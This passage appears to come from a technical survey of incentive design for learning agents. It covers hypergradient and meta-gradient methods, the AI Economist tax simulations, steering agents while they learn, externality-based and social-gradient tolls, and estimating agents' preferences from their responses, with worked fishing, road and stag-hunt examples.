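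A designer who also controls the training can stop most training runs early and give the rare long runs more weight. On average, the estimate is as accurate as with full-length training, but it varies more. The average run length falls from order K·2^K steps to order K². For K = 10, that is about 100 steps instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

When the agents are opponents in a game, the designer needs a smoothed equilibrium. *Differentiable Arbitrating in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) studies two players whose gains and losses always cancel, even after the designer changes their payoffs. Adding an entropy term with weight λ gives this game a single equilibrium, and the designer can differentiate through it using any solver that finds it. But λ must be small if the result is to approximate an equilibrium of the original game. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount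 factor of 0.9 and four actions per player, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.1 only if λ is at most 0.0018. With so little smoothing, the players' responses are again nearly flat almost everywhere and very steep near a tie.

Shen and colleagues penalise what the two players could gain by deviating, so they don't have to differentiate the equilibrium. The penalty weight must grow in inverse proportion to the gain the designer tolerates, and their bound on the number of iterations grows slightly faster than the weight. Cutting the tolerated gain to a tenth may therefore take more than ten times as much computation. For a single planner, they also offer a penalty based on the Bellman error, which is evaluated for the agent's choice in each state. The weight on this penalty grows only with the inverse square root of the tolerated error.

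Either method brings the players close to an equilibrium, but perhaps not the one real players would reach. A player's payoff is the same at every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, but the designer may prefer one equilibrium to another. The convergence proofs also do not cover games like the fishing ground, where players can gain or lose together.

### Designing against simulated learners

In larger games, designers often simulate the agents instead of calculating the equilibrium. The simulated agents use reinforcement learning, adjusting their policies by trial and error to earn more reward. Mguni and colleagues train them until they reach an equilibrium, record how well the designer does, and then use Bayesian optimisation to pick the next incentive. This technique fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to find a promising incentive to try, which reduces the number of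 full training runs needed.

One experiment applied the method to part of London's road network, with 8 junctions and 13 roads. After 150 evaluations, the designer had found three roads to toll, and congestion fell. In another, 2,000 agents, such as freelance taxi drivers, chose where to wait. Each preferred places with few others nearby, and the designer adjusted their rewards to match supply to expected demand.

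The agents do reach an equilibrium here because Mguni and colleagues consider only games with a potential, in which suitable learning methods converge. Adding incentives preserves the potential if every agent receives the same payment, but not in general, contrary to what they state. For example, paying one fishing firm a bonus of x1·x2 and the other nothing would make their effects on each other unequal, so the game would no longer have a potential. The designer must also know or closely approximate the real agents' nominal payoffs, and real agents may settle on a different equilibrium from the simulated ones.

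Waiting for an equilibrium every time is slow. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer differentiate through the agents' learning:

1. The agents act under the current incentives and update their policies.
2. They act again with the new policies, which shows the designer what the update achieved.
3. The designer traces this result back through the update to the incentives and adjusts them.

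In one test, three of five agents can each earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if the other two pull a lever, which loses them 1 each. The designer's best total, about 26, comes from paying each lever-puller slightly more than 1, and the method found this solution. A designer that used ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run shared its random seed with the search that had tuned the method's settings. It struggled because a payment affects behaviour only after the agents have learned from it, so the reward in any one round is a poor guide to how well that round's payments work.

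Yang and colleagues' method unrolls only a single learning step, and it can be short-sighted. In a simulated economy, heavy taxes on skilled workers quickly made incomes more equal, and the designer's measure of welfare peaked early. The agents then learned to work less, and productivity collapsed. It recovered only after the designer changed the tax rates. The designer also needs access to the agents' policies and learning steps, or models fitted to their behaviour. Agents that learn by another rule might respond differently.

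### Taxing a simulated economy

That economy comes from *The AI Economist* (2020). Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) followed it with a longer paper under the same main title. Four or ten agents move around a map, collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses to earn coins. At the start of every tax year, the designer sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue is shared equally among the agents. The agents and the designer are neural networks that learn together.

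To keep training stable, the agents first practise with low labour costs and no taxes. They then face random tax rates, so they learn to respond to whatever rates they see. The designer starts to optimise only after that.

In a simple economy where each agent makes one decision, the learned taxes matched the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is optimal there. In the full simulation with four agents, they beat Saez's formula by 8% on a measure of welfare that gives poorer agents more weight, and by 12% on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

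Saez's formula uses an elasticity, which measures how strongly incomes respond to taxes. An ordinary regression on the simulated data gave 0.87, but welfare was highest when the formula used a value of about 3, which Zheng and colleagues used for the comparison. The mismatch arises largely because the agents trade, while the formula assumes that they do not affect one another. When the designer raises a high bracket's rate, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and poorer agents earn less even though they do not pay that rate.

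The agents also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 160 coins and 10% above that. An agent that earns 150 in each of two years pays 120 in total, while one that earns 300 in one year and nothing in the other pays 78. The learned schedule rewarded this behaviour because its highest rates were on middle incomes. The reported gains already include the effect of this avoidance.

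It is less clear whether the gains would hold with different agents. Zheng and colleagues measured welfare with agents trained alongside the taxes, and good results do not show that those agents had reached an equilibrium. Yang and colleagues reimplemented the method on a smaller map with shorter simulations, and its taxes did no better than rates modelled on the US federal system. Yang and colleagues' own method beat those rates in three of four runs with staged training, but welfare collapsed in the fourth. These experiments were not exact replications, but they suggest that the result depends on details of training.

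*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the assumption that agents respond only in ways the simulation allows. For example, the simulated agents can shift income from one year to the next but cannot move abroad. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their results were not ready for real policy.

### Steering agents while they learn

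A designer can also treat the agents' current policies as the state of a system it controls, and change the incentives as that state changes. In the earlier stag hunt, for example, a hare is worth 3 and a shared stag 4 to each hunter. Suppose both hunters choose stag with the same probability and gradually shift towards whichever choice gives the higher payoff.

| Probability of stag | Earnings per hunter before payments | Payment for stag that must be exceeded |
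|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.74 | 2.6 |
| 37.5% | 2.44 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 |
| 100% | 4 | 0 |

As hunters switch from hare to stag, they often fail to coordinate. Their earnings fall before they rise, so a designer who tried to improve earnings at every step would never start. A designer who cares about the final outcome accepts the early loss and pays the hunters until stag hunting passes 75%. After that, they keep hunting stag without payments.

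A larger payment can even reduce the total cost. Suppose the probability q of hunting stag grows at a rate of q(1 − q) times the payoff advantage of stag over hare. A constant payment of 3 for hunting stag raises q from 10% to 75% at an expected total cost of 2.47 per hunter. A payment of 5 costs only 1.68 per hunter because it achieves the same increase in a third of the time.

In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) formalise this trade-off. Their designer maximises β times the quality of the agents' final policies, minus the total payments to them, so a designer with a larger β will pay more for better final policies. The agents follow a fixed rule that depends only on their current policies and rewards, whereas the no-regret learners discussed earlier may behave in any way that keeps their regret low. Huang and colleagues defend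 this assumption with evidence that people give too much weight to recent experience.

For a common class of learning rules, large enough payments over enough steps can provably bring agents close to any target, provided they start with some chance of taking every action. When there are two actions, the designer sets payments so that the first action's advantage is proportional to the gap between the target log-odds and the current ones. Each update then closes the same fraction of the gap. The target need not be an equilibrium, but if it isn't, the agents will drift away once the payments stop.

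Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when the designer is wrong about how fast the agents learn. They trained one strategy for slow learners, one for fast learners, and one that starts with an uncertain estimate of learning speed and updates it from the agents' behavior. The table shows how often each strategy brought two agents within 0.01 of the best outcome in a stag hunt, with average total payments in brackets.

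| Strategy | Agents learn slowly | Agents learn fast |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% (10.6) | 100% (8.2) |
| Designed for fast learners | 13% (7.6) | 100% (5.6) |
| Updates its beliefs | 87% (10.5) | 99% (6.1) |

Incentives tuned to one kind of learner can fail badly with another, even when the two differ only in how fast they learn. The designer recovers most of the loss by updating beliefs about how the agents learn, as long as the true learning rule is among those considered.

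When agents could be following any of many learning rules, tracking a belief about each possibility takes too much computation, so the designer first experiments to identify the agents and then steers them. In one test, ten agents of three possible types gave 59,049 combinations. Some types learned more slowly when payments were high, and the designer could recognise them only by offering enough to trigger the slowdown. The designer identified almost all the agents within 30 steps using well-chosen payments, but needed more than 300 using random ones.

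In *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024), the designer fits a polynomial to a few observations of how the agents' strategies change, instead of relying on a list of candidate rules. Because data are scarce, the designer also imposes two constraints: probabilities must remain valid, and agents must tend to move towards actions with higher payoffs. The designer then plans payments over a short horizon, applies the first one, observes the result and plans again.

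In a stag hunt, the agents ended almost exactly at the stag equilibrium on average over 100 starting points, with a typical run using only four observations. Two other ways of fitting the learning rule left the agents far from that equilibrium and used more than 20 times as much control effort. The method also steered chaotic play in a version of rock-paper-scissors to an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Tiny errors make long forecasts useless in this game, so the designer relies on frequent corrections.

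These experiments assume the designer can see the agents' probabilities, not just their actions. In a larger simulated stag hunt, Huang and colleagues showed that a designer can learn to steer neural-network agents by watching only their recent behaviour.

Both approaches require the power to change payoffs. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) considers a player without that power, who can steer the other players only through its own moves.

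## Correcting incentives without estimating preferences

To calculate a hypergradient, the designer must know how strongly the agents respond to each incentive. That response depends on the matrix D_x v, which contains second derivatives of the agents' private payoffs. A designer who observes only the agents' actions cannot see these derivatives. *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* gives the example of road tolls. Calculating them usually requires drivers' origins, destinations and values of time, which keep changing and are typically unknown to the operator.

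Suppose both fishing firms draw 4 units when there is no tax. Each unit might be worth 12 − X, where X is the total draw, as in the original example, or 24 − 2X, since either value would lead each firm to draw 4 units. A tax of 1 lowers each firm's draw by 1/3 in the first case and by 1/6 in the second, so the tax that brings each firm down to 3 units is 3 or 6, respectively.

The designer can keep correcting the tax until the agents reach the desired outcome, without estimating their payoffs. Alternatively, it could try several taxes and estimate the payoffs from the agents' responses, as Vasileiou and colleagues do in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, which the next section covers.

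### Moving each charge towards the externality

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, propose a correction based on the harm agents currently do. Let ℓ_i be agent i's nominal cost, Φ the social cost the designer wants to minimise, and p_i the charge per unit of agent i's action. After observing the actions x, the designer replaces p_i with

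(1 − β) p_i + β e_i(x), where e_i(x) = ∂Φ/∂x_i − ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i.

The externality e_i is the marginal social cost of the action minus its marginal cost to the agent. The step size β, between 0 and 1, determines how far the charge moves towards e_i.

If the fishing designer wants to maximise joint earnings, each firm's externality is the other firm's draw, so the firm's tax moves towards that amount. With β = 1, and with the firms reaching equilibrium before each correction, the tax goes from 0 to 4, 2.67, 3.11 and 2.96, and tends to 3. Measuring the harm only once, before introducing any tax, gave a tax of 4, which was too high, but measuring it again after every change corrects this error.

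The designer never uses the number 12. If a good season raised it to 15, the same rule would bring the tax to 3.75, the new optimum. But the designer needs to know how fast crowding lowers the value of a unit. If the value is 24 − 2X, the externality is twice the other firm's draw and the tax should tend to 6. A designer who charged only the draw itself would end up with a tax of 3.43 and achieve about four fifths of the possible gain in joint earnings.

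Road pricing has used similar ideas for some time. Sandholm (2002), in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, designed route prices that lead drivers to behave efficiently under any reasonable short-sighted adjustment process, without asking about their preferences. *Evolutionary Marginal Cost Pricing Scheme Implementation Based on Stochastic Traffic Flow Information* describes a trial-and-error method that recalculates tolls from observed traffic, so the operator does not need to know the demand for each trip.

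The charges stop changing only when each one equals the externality at the agents' equilibrium x*. Agent i's marginal cost including the charge, ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i + p_i, is then equal to ∂Φ/∂x_i. Since the agents are in equilibrium, their marginal costs satisfy the variational inequality

Σ_i (∂ℓ_i/∂x_i + p_i)(x_i − x*_i) ≥ 0 for every feasible x.

Replacing each marginal cost with ∂Φ/∂x_i gives

Σ_i ∂Φ/∂x_i · (x_i − x*_i) ≥ 0 for every feasible x.

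Therefore, no feasible change in the actions lowers the social cost to first order, and if Φ is convex, x* minimises the social cost. This proof does not use the response matrix, and it also covers agents whose actions are at a limit.

The externality update can therefore escape the flat region of the two-road example, where a designer following the hypergradient got stuck at tolls of 2 and 0. In this example, the externality on each road equals that road's share of the traffic. The table shows the corrections with β = 1/2, assuming drivers reach equilibrium each time.

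| Correction | Toll on road 1 | Toll on road 2 | Share on road 1 | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Road 1 is empty at the start and causes no harm, so its toll falls even though a small reduction would not attract any drivers. With β = 1, the designer would overcorrect, and all the traffic would switch back and forth between the roads forever.

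Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the resting point is unique if Φ is strictly convex. Joint earnings in the fishing example do not meet this condition, because they are the same however the firms split a total of 6 units. If the designer charges the firms separately and starts with rates of 1 and 0, the rates tend to 3.5 and 2.5, and the firms draw 2.5 and 3.5 units. This outcome is still optimal, but the rates differ by 1, as they did at the start.

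### Following the designer's own gradient

In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, Vasileiou and colleagues propose a rule that uses no information about the agents' costs. Their designer has an objective Φ that depends only on the actions, and replaces each charge p_i with

p_i + β ∂Φ/∂x_i.

The designer raises an agent's charge if more of that agent's action would increase the social cost, and lowers the charge if more of it would reduce the social cost.

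Suppose the designer wants each fishing firm to draw 3 units and measures its loss by half the sum of the squared deviations from that target. Each correction then changes a firm's tax by β(x_i − 3). With β = 1 and no initial tax, the tax goes from 0 to 1, 1.67, 2.11 and 2.41, and each correction removes a third of the remaining error. If a unit is worth 24 − 2X instead of 12 − X, the same rule still reaches the correct tax, which is now 6, but each correction removes only a sixth of the remaining error. In both cases, the designer doesn't need to know the 12 or 24, or how much crowding reduces the value of a unit.

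But the target has to be right. In the good season, when the value is 15 − X, this designer would raise the tax to 6 to keep each firm at 3 units, although joint earnings would be highest at 3.75 units each.

The hypergradient is the product of the response matrix and ∇Φ, and the social-gradient rule simply leaves the matrix out. To see why this works, let g = ∇Φ and suppose the designer changes the charges in the direction g. Let r be the resulting change in the agents' actions. The charges lower marginal payoffs one for one, so the marginal payoffs stay at zero only if D_x v · r = g. The social cost therefore changes at the rate

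g · r = rᵀ D_x v r.

In a strongly monotone game, this is negative for every nonzero r. Equivalently, the response matrix has a negative definite symmetric part. The agents might respond in unexpected proportions, but the social cost still falls unless g is already zero.

The argument can fail if the game is not strongly monotone. In the earlier upstream-downstream example, each firm's action lowers its own marginal payoff by 1 per unit, and the upstream firm's action also lowers the downstream firm's marginal payoff by 3 per unit. Suppose both firms are one unit above target, so the designer raises both charges equally. For each unit of increase, the upstream firm cuts back by 1. The downstream firm expands by 3 in response to that cut and cuts back by only 1 in response to its own charge, so its action rises by 2 and the designer's loss initially grows.

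Raising the upstream charge a third as fast as the downstream charge would prevent this. That ratio comes from the weights in Rosen's uniqueness condition, which depend on the private payoffs. Vasileiou and colleagues note that their rule could work under Rosen's condition instead of strong monotonicity, but only if the designer knew the weights.

### Why agents must adapt faster than the charges

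In the examples so far, the agents reach equilibrium before each correction, but a real designer usually sees actions that are still changing. Suppose the designer again wants 3 units per firm, but each firm changes its draw by only 0.1 times its marginal payoff between corrections.

| Designer's step β | If firms reach equilibrium each time | If firms adjust gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Error shrinks by two thirds per correction | Tax swings more and more widely |
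| 1 | Error shrinks by a third | Tax swings, but the swings fade |
| 0.1 | Error shrinks by 3% | Error eventually shrinks by 4%, without swings |

When the step is 4 and the firms adjust gradually, the tax climbs from 0 to 10.4, drops to −6.4 and then climbs to 14.9. The designer keeps raising the tax after it is high enough to bring the firms down to 3 units, because they are still drawing more than that. With a step of 0.1, the tax changes slowly enough for the firms to stay close to equilibrium, and the two columns are nearly the same.

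Both rules therefore use two timescales. In round k, the agents move a fraction k^(−a) of the way towards the actions given by their learning rule, and the designer's step size is k^(−b), where 0.5 < a < b ≤ 1. As in Liu and colleagues' single-loop algorithm, the designer's steps become negligible compared with the agents', so the agents' current actions come to approximate the equilibrium well. Both sequences of step sizes still sum to infinity, so neither the agents' actions nor the charges stall before reaching their targets.

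Choosing the amount of separation involves a trade-off. In a simulated two-player game, Vasileiou and colleagues found that the agents' lag distorted the charges more when the ratio of the step sizes shrank slowly, but the charges made less progress in the time available when the ratio shrank quickly.

The agents can follow any learning rule that would lead them to equilibrium if the charges were fixed. For the externality update, Maheshwari and colleagues add two conditions. The actions and charges must stay bounded, and the charges must converge in the idealised process where agents are always in equilibrium,

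dp/dt = e(x*(p)) − p.

This last condition has to be checked separately for each type of game, and the results vary in strength:

- **Network games.** Each agent's cost is quadratic in its own action and also depends on a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions, and the designer has a target for each agent. The charges converge from any starting point if the matrix of effects on marginal costs is symmetric and positive definite. For agents who use best responses, the 2022 paper only requires the eigenvalues of this matrix to have positive real parts, which allows one-way influence.
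- **Competing firms.** The 2022 paper studies the fishing game in its market form but adds environmental damage of λ times each firm's squared output. It proves convergence if λ is larger than the amount by which each unit of output lowers the price. This is stricter than necessary. With small enough steps, any positive λ closes the gap between the firms' rates, as long as every firm keeps producing.
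- **Road networks.** Here the designer charges each road its traffic times the slope of its travel time. On general networks, the tolls converge if they start close enough to the optimum and every cheapest route there carries some traffic. For parallel roads, the 2022 paper proves convergence without requiring a nearby start, in the limit where drivers choose routes without randomness.

The social-gradient rule converges from any starting point in a safe region of charges. Under charges in this region, the agents' equilibrium lies strictly inside their limits, and the designer's loss is smaller than it would be at any point where an agent is at a limit. The designer skips any correction that would take the charges outside the region. If each fishing firm can draw between 0 and 6 units, common taxes between about −3.4 and 9.4 are safe. But calculating this range requires knowing the number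 12, so the designer needs at least a cautious estimate of the region from some other source. Vasileiou and colleagues leave open whether knowing only the agents' limits would be enough.

A designer with fixed targets can avoid this requirement. In *Learning to Control Unknown Strongly Monotone Games*, Chandak, Bistritz and Bambos (2024) study designers who want the actions to satisfy linear equations, such as a total draw of 6 units. The designer changes the tax in proportion to X − 6, where X is the total draw, so it only has to observe X. If it sets a separate target for each firm, the method is identical to the social-gradient rule in the example.

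Chandak and colleagues prove that the actions meet the target with probability 1, from any starting charges, even if the agents receive noisy feedback. The designer does not need to know the agents' payoffs or limits, but some combination of actions strictly inside those limits must meet the target. The designer's steps must also shrink faster than the agents', with b > 1.5a.

The expected squared miss is guaranteed to shrink almost as fast as t^(−1/4), where t is the number of rounds. At this rate, reducing it tenfold may take about 10,000 times as many rounds. Chandak and colleagues attribute most of this slowness to the limits on the agents' actions. Without such limits, and under some conditions on the target equations, the expected squared miss would shrink in proportion to 1/t.

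### What the designer needs to know

| | Hypergradient methods | Externality update | Social-gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about agents' payoffs | How each action changes every marginal payoff | Marginal costs at the current actions, or the externalities directly | None |
| Designer's objective | May depend on incentives and actions | Convex function of the actions, which may include the agents' costs | Known, strongly convex function of the actions |
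| Starting charges | Outside any flat region | Anywhere in some games, near the optimum in general road networks | Inside a safe region, or anywhere if the designer has fixed targets |

The social-gradient rule needs no information about payoffs only because its objective does not include them. If the social cost is the sum of the agents' own costs, its gradient is

∂Φ/∂x_i = ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i + Σ_{j≠i} ∂ℓ_j/∂x_i,

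and a designer who does not know those costs cannot calculate it. For joint earnings in the fishing example, the gradient is 2X − 12, so the designer would need the 12 after all.

The charge itself supplies part of the missing information. An agent that has stopped strictly inside its limits has a marginal nominal cost of −p_i, because otherwise it would gain by moving. Putting −p_i in place of ∂ℓ_i/∂x_i turns the social-gradient rule into

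p_i + β(Σ_{j≠i} ∂ℓ_j/∂x_i − p_i),

which is the externality update. At such an equilibrium, the two rules therefore make the same correction, and the designer only has to know how each agent's action affects the others.

The externality is sometimes easy to compute. In an example from Maheshwari and colleagues, each energy user's private cost depends only on its own consumption, and the social cost adds a public cost that depends on everyone's consumption. The externality is then the marginal public cost, which a utility that knows its own supply costs can compute without knowing its customers' preferences.

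Correcting incentives is harder when agents suffer differently from the same harm. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) considers drivers who value their time differently. The harm from another car then depends on who else is using the road, which traffic counts do not show. Suppose travel time on each of two roads equals its share of the traffic, and half the drivers value their time three times as much as the other half. The best arrangement puts 5/12 of the traffic on one road and reserves that road for drivers with a high value of time. This lowers the total cost of travel time by about 4% compared with an even split.

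Even a designer who could see each driver's type might not reach this arrangement by charging current externalities. If both groups split evenly between the two roads, traffic and externalities are the same on each, so the tolls are equal and nobody has a reason to switch. The proof that resting points are optimal does not apply because the social cost is not convex here. Fujishima proposes charging drivers on each road as if it already had its optimal mix of drivers. The designer must know the drivers' values of time and the size of each group, but these tolls lead to the best arrangement when there are two groups and two separate roads.

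The designer also has to convert tolls from minutes into money. Brown and Marden (2013), in *Social Coordination in Unknown Price-Sensitive Populations*, point out that corrective taxes typically guarantee efficient behaviour only if the designer knows how sensitive people are to them. They derive tolls that limit the worst-case loss when the designer does not know this. In the earlier three-road network, suppose drivers value a minute at twice what the designer assumes, so each toll has half the intended effect. The externality update then settles at a total travel time of 66.7 thousand driver-minutes, compared with 66 at the optimum and 72 without tolls. A designer with a target quantity avoids this error by raising the charge until the quantity is right.

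The externality update also needs a charge for every agent or route. If the operator of that network can toll only road A, the update settles at 3.6 minutes, which was worse than no toll. The designer cannot align private and social marginal costs on the untolled roads, where both also matter.

Neither rule works for a designer who wants revenue or counts payments as a cost. When the objective depends only on the actions, the designer can stop once ∇Φ is zero, however strongly the agents respond. The revenue-maximising tax depends on how strongly they respond, so a designer who wants revenue has to learn this.

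## Estimating preferences from agents' responses

A designer who wants revenue from the two fishing firms can find the best tax by trying only two rates, if it knows the general form of the firms' payoffs. Suppose it knows that each firm's marginal nominal payoff is

a − b x_i − c x_j,

where x_i is the firm's own draw and x_j is its rival's, but it does not know a, b or c. A firm that can move both ways stops where this expression equals its tax rate. With no tax, both firms draw 4 units, so a − 4(b + c) = 0. With a tax of 3, both draw 3 units, so a − 3(b + c) = 3. Together, the equations give a = 12 and b + c = 3. A common tax p therefore raises 2p(12 − p)/3, which is highest at p = 6, a rate the designer has not yet tried.

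The same reasoning applies to any equilibrium strictly inside the agents' limits, where each agent's marginal nominal payoff plus its marginal incentive is zero. The designer set the incentive, so it knows the marginal incentive and can infer the marginal nominal payoff. Estimating payoffs from equilibrium behaviour is called inverse game theory. Economists who do this usually must use existing data, whereas a designer can choose its incentives to produce the data it needs.

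### What responses reveal

If the designer never offered a payment or imposed a tax, every equation would have zero on one side. Doubling a, b and c would then fit the data equally well, so the designer could learn preferences only up to scale. A tax is a known amount of money, so it lets the designer measure preferences in monetary units.

The two common taxes can't determine b and c separately, because the firms draw equal amounts under each tax and that amount depends only on the sum b + c. Taxing the firms at different rates makes it possible to distinguish b from c. The table shows the draws that three candidate models predict, all with a = 12.

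| Taxes on firms 1 and 2 | b = 2, c = 1 | b = 2.5, c = 0.5 | b = 3, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 3 and 0 | 2 and 5 | 2.75 and 4.25 | 3 and 4 |

The firms actually draw 2 and 5 units under the last pair of taxes, so b = 2 and c = 1.

The designer doesn't need to know b and c separately to set a common tax, but it does if it wants the firms to draw different amounts. Suppose it wants them to draw 4 and 2 units and wrongly assumes that they do not affect each other, so that b = 3 and c = 0. It would charge them rates of 0 and 6, and they would draw 6 and 0 units.

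An agent's responses do not reveal preferences about effects that its own actions cannot change. Suppose each unit that one firm draws also does 5 worth of damage to the other firm's nets. The other firm cannot reduce this damage by changing its own draw, so it responds to every tax exactly as before. But joint earnings now peak at a total draw of 3.5 units, which requires a tax of 6.75 instead of 3. A designer can therefore learn from responses how to reach a target without learning which target is best for the agents. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, Vasileiou and colleagues leave such effects out of the agents' estimated costs and assume that the designer already knows the social cost it wants to minimise.

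Excitation means enough variation in the incentives for the responses to reveal the unknown parameters. The variation must also be large enough to stand out from noise. Subtracting one firm's equation from the other's gives

b − c = (p1 − p2)/(x2 − x1).

Suppose the designer's record of p1 − p2 is wrong by 0.3. If the true taxes were 3 and 0, the draws differ by 3, and the error changes the estimate of b − c by 0.1. If the true taxes were 3.3 and 3, the draws differ by 0.3, and the same error changes the estimate by 1.

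Researchers measure excitation with an information matrix. Each response gives a vector of the coefficients on the unknown parameters, here (1, −x_i, −x_j). To build the matrix, the designer multiplies each vector by its own transpose and adds up the results. The smallest eigenvalue measures the evidence about the combination of parameters that the data cover worst. This eigenvalue is zero after the two common taxes, because they provide no evidence about b − c.

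### Learning while steering

Ratliff and Fiez (2018), in *Adaptive Incentive Design*, let the designer estimate preferences and steer the agents at the same time. Each agent's nominal cost is a weighted sum of known functions, and the designer does not know the weights. It has a target for the agents' actions and for the payment each agent makes or receives there. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer announces the incentives and observes the agents' actions.
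2. It calculates each agent's marginal nominal cost from the incentive and compares it with the marginal cost its current estimate predicts at the observed actions.
3. It adjusts the estimated weights to reduce the squared error. It also rules out any weights under which an agent's past action would have been a local maximum of its cost instead of a minimum.
4. It chooses new incentives that would make the target an equilibrium, with the desired payments, if the estimates were correct.

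The last step is to solve two linear equations for each agent and check one curvature condition. A rate and a constant are normally enough to satisfy both equations.

Without noise, the prediction errors shrink to zero, but the estimates can still be wrong. Suppose the fishing designer wrongly believes that b = 2.5 and c = 0.5 and wants each firm to draw 3 units. It charges a tax of 3 and both firms draw 3 units, so it has no prediction error to correct. The wrong estimates matter only when the designer wants the firms to draw different amounts from each other.

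Ratliff and Fiez assume persistent excitation to prove that the estimates converge to the true weights. With ordinary gradient steps, the estimation error then shrinks exponentially. Their version of the condition requires every response by itself to provide information about every weight. An agent who chooses a single number provides only one equation per round, so the condition can hold only if that agent has one unknown weight. The usual, less strict version requires only that the responses over some fixed number of rounds together reveal all the weights.

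One of their simulations shows what happens when excitation fails. Two agents each choose an angle, and each wants to be close to zero but far from the other. Agent i's cost is

−θ_i cos(x_i) + cos(x_i − x_j),

and the designer does not know θ_i. This parameter enters the marginal cost as θ_i sin(x_i), so an agent at angle zero reveals nothing about it. In one run the excitation dropped to zero for one agent, and one of the two estimates did not appear to converge. Penalising large incentives restored the excitation, and the estimate converged. But the smaller incentives also left a second stable equilibrium far from the target, whereas the larger ones had made the target the only equilibrium.

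If each equation contains random noise, the designer has to shrink its adjustments over time. Ratliff and Fiez prove that, under some further conditions, the average squared prediction error then converges to the variance of the noise, which is the best any prediction could achieve. They do not prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones.

In another simulation, a regulator wanted two competing firms to charge prices of 5 and 7. The prices came close to these targets almost immediately, but the regulator's estimates took much longer to become accurate because the prices then varied little. A designer who steers agents well therefore removes much of the variation it needs for learning. Larger random shocks to demand made the regulator learn faster.

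### Probing and exploiting

A designer that deliberately varies the incentives in a fixed share of rounds keeps learning, but it also keeps missing its target in those rounds, so its average loss never falls to zero. Vasileiou and colleagues show that the designer can vary the incentives less and less often and still learn the preferences. Their estimates converge as long as the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix grows faster than log t, where t is the number of rounds. This is a weaker condition than persistent excitation, under which the eigenvalue grows in proportion to t.

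One way to estimate agents' preferences is to assume that each agent's marginal cost is a polynomial in everyone's actions, with unknown coefficients. This requires a lot of data when there are many agents. If marginal costs are quadratic, each agent has 10 unknown coefficients when there are 3 agents and 5,151 when there are 100.

In each round, the designer adds up the reciprocals of the information matrix's eigenvalues. This sum measures how uncertain the estimates still are, and the designer compares it with 1/(t^γ log t), where γ is a constant and 1/2 ≤ γ < 1.

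- If the sum is larger, the designer probes. It charges random rates, observes the response and updates its estimates. It ignores the response if any agent is at a limit, because that agent's marginal cost need not match the rate. A firm that draws nothing at a tax of 13, for example, reveals only that a is at most 13 + c x_j.
- Otherwise, the designer exploits what it has learned. It uses the affine rule from an earlier section, with the slope that would be correct if its estimates were correct, and does not update them.

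The number of probing rounds grows in proportion to t^γ log t. The table shows how their share falls when γ = 1/2, taking the constant of proportionality as 1.

| Total rounds | Probing rounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 921 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 13,816 | 1.4% |

The squared estimation error is at most of order log t divided by the smallest eigenvalue, which grows as t^γ log t, so the squared error shrinks as t^(−γ). At γ = 1/2, the error itself shrinks as t^(−1/4), so reducing it tenfold may take 10,000 times as many rounds.

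Vasileiou and colleagues measure the designer's regret against an oracle who knows the agents' costs and charges the right rates from the start. Regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the squared difference between the actual social cost and the oracle's. A probing round adds a roughly constant amount on average, so probing adds order t^γ log t in total. An exploiting round adds at most order t^(−γ), so exploiting adds at most order t^(1−γ) in total. Probing dominates when γ is at least 1/2, so γ = 1/2 gives the lowest bound, t^(1/2) log t. Increasing γ beyond 1/2 improves the estimates but raises the regret bound.

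Squaring makes small losses count for less. Under the theorem's assumptions, the loss in an exploiting round could be proportional to the estimation error, so the unsquared losses could add up to about t^(3/4). But if the social cost is smooth at its minimum, a small error causes a loss proportional to the square of the error, so the unsquared total is also of order t^(1/2) log t.

The result improves on the guarantee in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), which covered only agents who do not affect one another. That paper defined the designer's regret as its total squared distance from the target, and the best bound was t^(2/3) log t.

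Both methods require the designer to know its target in advance. A designer who wants revenue from a plain per-unit tax can't know this target, because the best tax depends on the preferences the designer is trying to learn. The designer could recalculate the best tax whenever its estimates change, but the regret theorem does not cover this.

### Noise in the agents' own costs

So far, the noise has affected only the record of the incentives, as it would for a statistical agency that estimates preferences from imperfect data about the taxes people faced. If the agents' own costs fluctuate, the estimates can be wrong no matter how much data the designer collects.

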